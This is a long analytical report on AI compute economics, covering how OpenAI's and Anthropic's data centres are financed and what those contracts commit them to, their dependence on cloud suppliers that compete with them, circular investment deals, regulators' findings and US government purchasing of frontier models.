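OpenAI originally wanted its own data centres and spent much of 2025 looking for sites, but then found that lenders would charge it a significant premium. Lenders offered much better terms when a company with stronger credit, such as Oracle, signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity together and share the risk of cost overruns. For a site in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI settled for control of the design while a SoftBank-backed company builds and operates it.

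Anthropic's credit is also limited. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to the newsletter thezvi. In October it arranged financing that relies partly on Broadcom's credit. Four financial companies, including Bank of America and Blackstone, will fund a new company that buys $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom will cover any shortfall between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt.

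Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion. Broadcom guarantees the debt up to $29 billion, so Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA noted that Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies use them. The guarantee may therefore cost Broadcom the most when it is already losing Anthropic's business.

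### Building and renting

Google is the most independent developer because it has its own chips and data centres. It can decide how to divide new TPUs between Gemini and its cloud customers, but it still needs enough electricity and outside factories to make the chips.

Meta also builds mostly for itself, and has pledged $600 billion for data centres over three years, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek report from November 2025. Meta has no large cloud business for renting out spare chips, so if its models fail to attract users, it will need other uses for the chips, such as advertising.

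xAI has the opposite problem, with more capacity than its own products need. In its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX described training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting computing there and at Colossus 1 to Anthropic. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). That is about $5 billion from the maker of a product that competes with Grok.

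OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity. Renting lets a young company reach an enormous scale without owning land or power plants. By April 2026, OpenAI had secured 10 gigawatts in the United States, three years before its target date, and had signed for 3 of them in the previous 90 days. In return, the company pays the supplier's profit margin, commits to contracts that last for years, and relies on a supplier whose interests may conflict with its own if the supplier also makes models. Anthropic has begun to reduce its dependence on suppliers through a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips itself and pays partners for the building, power and operation.

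### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's S-1 prospectus lists these contracts in unusual detail. The figures below come from the 26 October version, as compiled by Tom's Hardware.

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
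| Google | TPU capacity | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Amazon's Trainium chips | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
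| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure its site in time |
| AMD | AMD chips | Probably over $20 billion | Not fixed | Only if AMD breaks the contract |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | Further TPUs, delivered 2028–2031 | $125–150 billion, estimated | Not fixed | Not disclosed |

Press reports have put Anthropic's total computing commitments at $265.6 billion, about $450 billion and up to $807 billion, and each figure is reasonable for what it counts. The $265.6 billion figure covers minimum purchases under contracts that existed on 30 June. It excludes equipment leases, including Broadcom's, and everything Anthropic signed later.

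The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion, quoted by thezvi, covers cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years. The named deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda total about $338 billion. The SpaceX agreements, then worth up to $84.5 billion, would bring the total to about $423 billion, and smaller cloud deals could account for the rest. Adding the Broadcom leases would bring it far above $450 billion, so the Journal evidently left them out.

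Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) divides the total into $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $84.5 billion for SpaceX and $20 billion for AMD. About 80% of this is spending that Anthropic cannot cancel or must pay regardless of usage. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom together also account for about 80% of the total.

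The largest of the three totals, $807 billion, adds up everything in the table above, including the deals without fixed amounts. MarketWatch arrived at the same maximum, according to IBTimes UK. The total combines minimum payments with ceilings and estimates, so it reflects what Anthropic might spend, which is more than it is required to spend.

Later versions of the prospectus replaced these tallies with Anthropic's own total. On 2 November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of contractual obligations, including $313.8 billion of purchase commitments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Nearly all the rest is leases, some of which run until 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments because those contracts have no fixed price. By 10 November, the total had risen to $900.9 billion.

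| Total | Date | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | 30 June | Minimum purchases, without equipment leases | Tom's Hardware |
| About $450 billion | Draft prospectus | Cloud agreements | thezvi |
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September | Six suppliers, including Broadcom's leases | Reuters |
| $782–807 billion | 26 October | All named deals, including ceilings and estimates | Tom's Hardware |
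| $900.9 billion | 10 November | All purchase commitments and leases | Observer |

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its commitments are harder to determine. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German website for investors, puts them at just over $730 billion, based on company statements and press reports. The total includes $300 billion for Oracle, $250 billion for Microsoft, $138 billion for Amazon, about $22 billion for CoreWeave and about $20 billion for the chip maker Cerebras, though many of these amounts are upper limits.

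OpenAI's forecasts measure planned spending, which may not match its contracts. The company expected to spend roughly $600 billion on compute through 2030 and later raised this to about $750 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that a July presentation to investors put the figure at $856 billion. Even so, a person with knowledge of OpenAI's figures said in September that the company was still very short of compute.

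The two companies have made similar commitments relative to their revenue. OpenAI's $730 billion is 14 to 15 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic's $900.9 billion is about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, or more than 15 times if the contracts without fixed prices count too.

### What happens if revenue falls

Many of the contracts above are take-or-pay commitments, under which the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. An ordinary software company, by contrast, pays less for hosting when it loses customers. Anthropic wrote in the draft that Reuters saw, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Its agreement with Amazon has similar terms.

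Anthropic has committed to large fixed payments to SpaceX for computing capacity. It started in May at $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). After several extensions, the price will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, about 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If revenue fell by a third, to $11.3 billion, the same payment would equal 82% of it.

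Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion under all its commitments in the year to September 2027, an average of $17.7 billion a quarter. Payments will probably start lower and rise as suppliers deliver more capacity, but the average is enough for a rough comparison.

| Quarterly revenue | SpaceX payments as share of revenue | All commitments due as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $25.0 billion (third quarter plus 47%, the latest growth rate) | 37% | 71% |
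| $17.0 billion (third quarter) | 55% | 104% |
| $11.3 billion (third quarter minus a third) | 82% | 156% |

Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay for the computing capacity it has ordered. To hold compute at 58% of revenue, it would have to average about $30 billion of revenue a quarter over that year. One more quarter at its latest growth rate would take it most of the way to that level.

A one-third fall in revenue would not bankrupt Anthropic quickly. Its revenue would fall short of the payments by $6.4 billion a quarter, before salaries and other costs, but it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it listed. The danger grows once suppliers have delivered everything. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals with stated amounts will then cost about $103 billion a year. With revenue a third below its current level, Anthropic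 would take in about $45 billion a year, $58 billion less than those deals would cost.

Anthropic's best protection is its right to end its computing agreements with SpaceX. Their fixed periods end in January and March 2027, so with 90 days' notice Anthropic could end them in late April and late June, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Ending both would save about $37 billion a year, nearly two thirds of the gap. But SpaceX has the same right, so Anthropic could lose the capacity when it needs it most.

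Other terms would make a fall in revenue more damaging. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its lease payments by giving Broadcom notes that convert into shares. The notes pay 9% interest, but if Anthropic's revenue fails to meet certain conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the notes can convert at 85% of the market price. A billion dollars of notes would then convert into shares worth nearly $1.2 billion, at the expense of existing shareholders. A developer with unused chips also has a reason to cut prices, because it pays for the chips anyway and gains from any sale that more than covers the electricity. If several developers had spare capacity at once, the price war of 2026 could get much fiercer.

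OpenAI is closer to this problem. Its revenue is nearly 20% below its internal plan, according to the German article. Its contract with Oracle starts in 2027 and runs for about five years at an average cost of around $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion. Oracle shares the risk, since OpenAI may account for about 45% of Oracle's order backlog and Oracle's credit rating is only one step above junk. Oracle's shares fell 9.4% on 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue was flat.

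OpenAI and Anthropic could both point to spring 2026 to defend their contracts. A developer that orders too little compute loses customers to outages and pays extra for short-term capacity, but ordering too much means paying for idle chips. Demand has so far grown faster than Anthropic planned, and its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects any return to profit to last only a quarter or two. Both views will be hard to test until the big deliveries of 2027 arrive.

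### Whether more compute makes better models

Axios wrote in April that compute was the factor "most likely to define who wins" the AI race. Anthropic loosened its usage limits as soon as it got more chips, which is strong evidence that compute constrains how much a developer can sell. There is weaker evidence that the developer with the most compute will have the best model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all rivals, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a modest amount by current standards. A chip of the kind in Colossus 1 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps a third of that in real training, so 220,000 of them would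 complete 10^26 operations in about 16 days.

A single data centre can therefore train such a model in a few weeks, and Anthropic rents far more than one. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on research, training and internal use in half a year, which must have paid for much besides final training runs. Much of it presumably went on experiments and on running Claude for Anthropic's own staff. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. More compute can improve models by letting researchers test more ideas, even if the final training run stays the same size.

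Anthropic has less computing capacity of its own than Google, so it benefits if investors accept Kaplan's argument that good methods matter more than large data centres. But Anthropic is also asking investors, in its prospectus, to accept $900 billion of compute commitments, which gives it an equally strong reason to emphasise compute, and Kaplan's figure for training operations is a specific factual statement. xAI's experience also supports Kaplan. Grok still trails its rivals despite SpaceX's rapid expansion, and Anthropic has used some of the same data centres to run more popular models.

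### Chinese developers and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China for years, but Chinese developers could still rent them in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule covers the use of chips and is separate from the government's controls on exporting models.

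Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If the estimate is right, compute affects how fast a developer improves, even if it does not determine who has the best methods. But Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful, and it may find other chips.

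The effect on sales outside China may appear more slowly, because many Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own chips. American cloud companies can keep serving the existing versions at low prices, and their customers would notice the rule only when a new version came late.

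## Suppliers that are also rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies that make competing models. Many of those companies also own part of the developer they supply, sell its models to their own cloud customers and use the models themselves. In its prospectus, Anthropic called its cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*).

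Each role gives the supplier a different interest. As an investor, Amazon wants Anthropic's value to rise. As a cloud provider, it wants Anthropic to use as much computing power as possible, whether or not Anthropic makes money from it. As a reseller, it wants customers to buy Claude through Amazon rather than directly from Anthropic, and as a competitor, it would prefer that they choose Amazon's own models. Anthropic can't be sure which interest Amazon will put first when chips are short.

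### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and has promised up to $15 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Amazon owns roughly 9% of the company and holds notes that could convert into another 11%. At the listing price, its stake was worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic is also a very large customer of Amazon's cloud business, which has built the Rainier data-centre campus to train and run Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

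Anthropic gains computing capacity and a sales force. When customers buy Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Amazon and Google brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue this way in 2023 and 47% in 2025. With Microsoft included, the share was 48% in the first half of 2026.

Selling through cloud companies is getting more expensive for Anthropic. In 2025 they kept about $351 million of $2.16 billion in sales, or 16 cents on the dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to all its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, while sales through the cloud companies came to about $7.8 billion. If the cloud companies received nearly all of those fees, they kept about 35 cents on the dollar, though the true rate would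 be lower if Anthropic also paid other partners.

Anthropic's accounting for these fees also makes its revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told its investors that this inflates the figure by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it sets the price and delivers the service, so accounting rules call for the full amount. Even if Anthropic's method is correct, comparing its revenue with OpenAI's can be misleading. Deducting $2.7 billion would reduce Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 by about 17%.

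Anthropic also depends on the cloud companies to collect payments from customers. They were responsible for 60% of the $909 million that customers owed it at the end of 2025, so a dispute with one of them could delay those payments. PitchBook pointed out that if Amazon or Google reduced its commitment, Anthropic would lose both sales and the support of a major shareholder. But Amazon would hurt itself by putting pressure on Anthropic, because its stake would lose value and it might lose a customer for which it has built entire data centres.

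### Google and Anthropic

Google competes with Anthropic more directly than Amazon does, because Gemini is a frontier model that many businesses consider alongside Claude. Google has nevertheless invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and committed another $20 billion, subject to performance targets. Its stake in Anthropic is at least 6.6%.

This arrangement gives Google some protection if businesses prefer Claude to Gemini, because Google still earns money from its chips, its cloud fees and its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic is also a large outside customer for Google's TPUs, and its spending helps pay for designing the next generation.

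Google supplies a competitor with chips that it could use itself, and it doesn't seem to have many to spare. In June it agreed to pay SpaceX, another competitor, $920 million a month to rent chips, according to Moon's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month* (2026). The contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips and runs from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026).

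Anthropic needs Google's computing capacity and could not leave quickly. It told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion, in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. The deal gave OpenAI money and computing power when few others would provide them at that scale, but it later made OpenAI's models harder to buy, because large companies that ran everything on Amazon's cloud could not get them there. In a leaked memo, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called the partnership foundational but wrote that it "has also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI ended Microsoft’s exclusivity today*.

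OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon forced it to renegotiate with Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft had considered legal action over the Amazon agreement. Under the new terms, announced in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI can sell through any cloud, though its products will normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling them.

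OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its sales until 2030, including sales on Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). The companies have capped the total but have not published the figure. Particle News puts it at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of sales.

Microsoft also got rid of a clause that would have cut off its access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, meaning a largely independent system that can do most paid work better than people. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company had accepted the loss of exclusivity "in return for certainty".

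Microsoft now has more freedom to compete as well. Under terms that OpenAI published in October 2025, Microsoft may pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners. By June 2026 it was developing its own frontier models, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). Microsoft also resells Claude and has invested in Anthropic.

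Microsoft still relies heavily on OpenAI for its AI business. OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026 and owed it $6.0 billion at year-end, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ*. That debt equals about three months of sales to OpenAI at the year's average rate. OpenAI accounted for only about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue, which was $331.8 billion according to its *Annual Report 10-K* (2026), but about 70% of its AI sales, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*.

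### Why SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic

SpaceX rents data centres to Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Grok. It has no reported stake in Anthropic and does not resell Claude.

Colossus 1 was poorly suited to training Grok because SpaceX had filled it with several kinds of Nvidia chip, and training works best when thousands of identical chips run in sync. Anthropic could use the site to answer customers' requests, which needs fewer chips working together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. SpaceX also had trouble with delays in the connection between Colossus 1 and its other data centres, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

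xAI was short of people too. Its team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, had shrunk from more than 20 to fewer than five by mid-May, Huxiu reported. Eight of its co-founders had left. Chips that nobody can use well still lose value every month, so almost any rent was better than leaving them idle.

The rent was also far more than xAI could earn from its own products. SpaceX's AI division took in about $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of nearly $2.5 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's first contract was worth $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times the division's revenue. Anthropic could afford this because its revenue was about twice what it spent on compute. The chips were worth more to Anthropic than to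 xAI, so both companies gained from the lease.

The timing also helped SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June and could show investors a new source of income. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026), Martin Alderson, a software developer who writes about AI, concluded that three explanations probably all applied: preparation for the share sale, a real shortage of compute, and an advantage in building data centres.

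SpaceX helped a rival by renting chips to Anthropic, which could then relax the usage limits that had been driving customers away. Musk appears to recognise the danger. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports his warning in November that renting out computing might become more profitable than developing new AI, which he described as "Sell compute because we can't compete". He also told engineers that wasting chips was a firing offence. A company that gets used to the rent may find it hard to take the chips back for its own research, which might not pay off for years.

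Musk says SpaceX itself asked for the short initial term of 180 days so that it could take back the capacity if its own needs grew. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" if that happened. Anthropic has reason to be careful with this supplier. Huxiu reported that xAI trained its coding model on Claude's answers for months, and that after Anthropic cut off access, xAI's engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary. The last reported use was in mid-May, after the two companies had announced their deal.

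### What suppliers can do and how developers protect themselves

A supplier can use its position against a developer in several ways, most of them hard to see from outside. It can raise the price when a contract ends, or charge a higher fee for each sale. Google's rent to SpaceX works out to about $8,400 per chip per month. Anthropic's first contract worked out to at most $5,700, though the chips differ and the included services may too.

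A cloud company can also decide who gets scarce chips first. It can list its own model at the top of its catalogue, or pay its salespeople more for selling it. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies could favour their own models, and that conflicts of interest could "adversely affect our access to compute".

Access to a rival's commercial information may be a supplier's most useful advantage. Anthropic says that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate computing and how hard they sell Claude. For example, if Google knows what a hospital group pays for Claude on Google Cloud, it can work out how low to price Gemini to win the account. Anthropic presents this only as a risk, so its statement is weak evidence that any supplier has behaved this way.

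Developers mainly defend themselves by using several suppliers. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, so no single company can shut it down. OpenAI has also diversified, ending Microsoft's exclusivity and signing with Oracle and Amazon. Using several suppliers protects developers only partly, because getting software to run well on a different type of chip takes considerable work, and a replacement supplier might have no spare capacity.

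Long contracts also help, because a supplier that has promised capacity until 2036 cannot easily give it to its own researchers in 2028. But the developer has to keep paying, so it gives up the threat to leave, which is a supplier's main reason to treat it fairly.

Anthropic has protected itself more fully against control by shareholders. Most of its strategic business partners hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as the shares sold to the public but no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A Class N share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the partner gives up influence without losing much resale value. The $26 billion of shares that chip and cloud companies bought at the listing were also Class N, according to Gerke, in *Anthropic peilt 1,4 Billionen US-Dollar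 Bewertung an*. Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer's seat at Anthropic, but Microsoft held a non-voting observer's seat at OpenAI for some months after the board fired and rehired Sam Altman in November 2023.

Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap. These limits probably do more to help the investors avoid regulatory trouble than to protect Anthropic. A supplier that controls a developer's chips and half its sales can also influence the developer without voting rights.

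### Circular finance

In circular finance, a chip or cloud company invests in a developer, which then spends the money on the investor's products. The investor gets shares, and its own money comes back as revenue.

Amazon will invest its next $15 billion in Anthropic in instalments of $5 billion, each released when Anthropic reaches an agreed level of computing capacity. Part of that capacity will come from Amazon, so Anthropic will receive the money as its Amazon bills grow. With the $18 billion already invested, Amazon will have provided up to $33 billion, and Anthropic will have promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon. Even if Anthropic spent the full $33 billion on Amazon's cloud, it would need to find the other $77 billion elsewhere. But if it paid in equal amounts over ten years, the $33 billion would cover the first three years.

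Other deals have the same structure. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul AI Anthropic ajunge să valoreze 350 miliarde dolari*. Microsoft has paid OpenAI $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion, and OpenAI has agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*.

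| Investor and developer | Invested or promised | Purchases promised in return | Investment as share of purchases | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | Up to $43 billion | At least $114.5 billion | 38% | Alba and colleagues |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Up to $33 billion | At least $110 billion | 30% | Alba and colleagues |
| Microsoft and Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $5 billion | $30 billion | 17% | StartupCafe |
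| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13 billion | $250 billion | 5% | CentrumXP |

Critics argue that such deals make demand for AI look stronger than it is. A cloud company reports fast-growing AI sales, its share price rises, and other companies build more data centres in response, although the developer paid for some of those sales with the cloud company's own money. The deals can also push up the developer's valuation, which gives the investor a paper profit. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to about $350 billion with the Microsoft deal, in which Nvidia also agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Newsquawk noted that similar arrangements in earlier technology cycles raised doubts about how long the revenue would last.

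Defenders reply that this is ordinary vendor finance, in which a seller helps customers pay for expensive equipment, as aircraft and car makers routinely do. The customer repays the cost from its own income, and the seller has a good reason to check that the customer is financially sound. Vendor finance can still go badly wrong. Around 2000, makers of telephone equipment lent heavily to new network companies and lost billions when many of those companies failed.

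The best test of whether a developer's spending is circular is whether its own customers are paying for it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used only $9.4 billion of investors' money in its whole history, although it spent about $16 billion on computing in the previous 18 months alone. Customers must have paid for most of that, so Anthropic's spending up to then was mostly not circular.

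The evidence for OpenAI is more mixed. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in a single year was twice the total Microsoft has ever invested in it, so that investment cannot explain most of those sales. But OpenAI still spends far more cash than it takes in, so it needs investors' money to pay its suppliers. The developers' customers may also depend on investors, since many of the heaviest buyers of AI are start-ups funded by venture capital. Anthropic's customers also include the cloud companies themselves.

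Circular finance concentrates risk even where demand is real. If OpenAI's growth stopped, Microsoft could at once lose its largest AI customer, some of the money OpenAI owes it, and much of the value of its roughly 27% stake in the company.

### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a staff report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the FTC (2025), the cloud companies obtained equity, shares of revenue and some rights to be consulted or to exclude rivals, and they required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. Staff were concerned that the deals could limit other companies' access to computing and talent, make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud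 companies sensitive information. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

The FTC has since concentrated on Microsoft. It opened an investigation in November 2024, and by February 2026 it had demanded information from at least six of Microsoft's competitors, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*. Most of the questions concern software licensing and whether Microsoft makes its products more expensive to run on other clouds. About a third of the questions in an earlier demand to Microsoft were about AI, including whether investing in OpenAI had led it to abandon its own competing projects. Judging by Microsoft's new models, any such effect seems to have faded, but we can't tell from them what it would have built without OpenAI. The FTC has announced no decision.

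A newer FTC inquiry, which became public at the end of September, covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies but concerns risks to consumers rather than the partnerships (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered the same three partnerships but did not open a full investigation into any of them. In September 2024 it decided that Anthropic's British business was too small for Amazon's investment to qualify for review. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and in March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The European Commission reached a similar view of Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the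 Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large technology platforms.

Some of these decisions might be different today. Anthropic's revenue has grown so much that its British sales are probably now large enough to count. But merger law depends mainly on whether an investor can influence or control a company, and Class N shares make that harder to establish. The FTC staff's concerns about access to chips, the cost of switching and sensitive information come from supply contracts, so they would remain even if Amazon and Google sold all their Anthropic shares.

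## How governments buy frontier models

Many US agencies access frontier models through the same cloud companies that supply the developers and compete with them. A government purchase involves more steps than a business purchase, and a developer can fail at any step even if officials like its model.

### From contract to rollout

An agency first needs a contract it can legally order from, known as a contract vehicle. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, runs one called the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products at pre-negotiated prices. The GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule in August 2025, and state and local governments can order from it too, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

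The service then needs security approval. Civilian agencies rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which checks whether a cloud service protects government data well enough. Approval takes so long that developers have sold their models to agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while waiting for their own approval. The Pentagon has a separate scale of Impact Levels. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and levels 6 and 7 cover classified work.

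The model also has to run somewhere the government has approved. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle already operate secure clouds that the Pentagon can use instead of building new ones, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. For civilian purchases, GSA rules that took effect on 19 October 2026 generally confine government data to agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. A developer without its own approved hosting therefore depends on a cloud company even more when selling to the government than when selling commercially.

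Lawyers also have to settle the terms of use, and staff get accounts only when everything else is in place. The Pentagon announced on 9 February 2026 that it would offer ChatGPT to its staff, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Staff first got access 203 days later, on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. In a January memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Updating an approved service should be much quicker than approving a new one, so the 30-day target favours developers whose services the Pentagon has already approved.

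### The prototype agreements of July 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The contracts were prototype agreements, under which a company builds and tests a system before the military decides whether to use it widely. The Pentagon wanted AI agents for national security work but did not name the missions. xAI won its award shortly after its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts.

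The Intercept published much more detail in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. All four agreements provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, brief it on what future models may do, and comment on its AI strategy. In return they may receive test data for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. Their engineers and policy staff also join the military in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis through discussion.

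The developers also agreed to forecast the risks of their own coming models. The Pentagon has a sensible reason for this arrangement, since no one else knows as much about models that do not yet exist. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that it is a conflict of interest. She said the companies' past forecasts had offered little evidence and had favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. An independent assessor would answer her objection only if the developers gave it the same early access to their models that they have themselves.

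Later amendments widened the work, although the government blacked out most of the additions. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 allows OpenAI's engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, which direct operations in a region or field of war. A supplier is much harder to replace when its engineers work directly with users than when it only provides access to its software.

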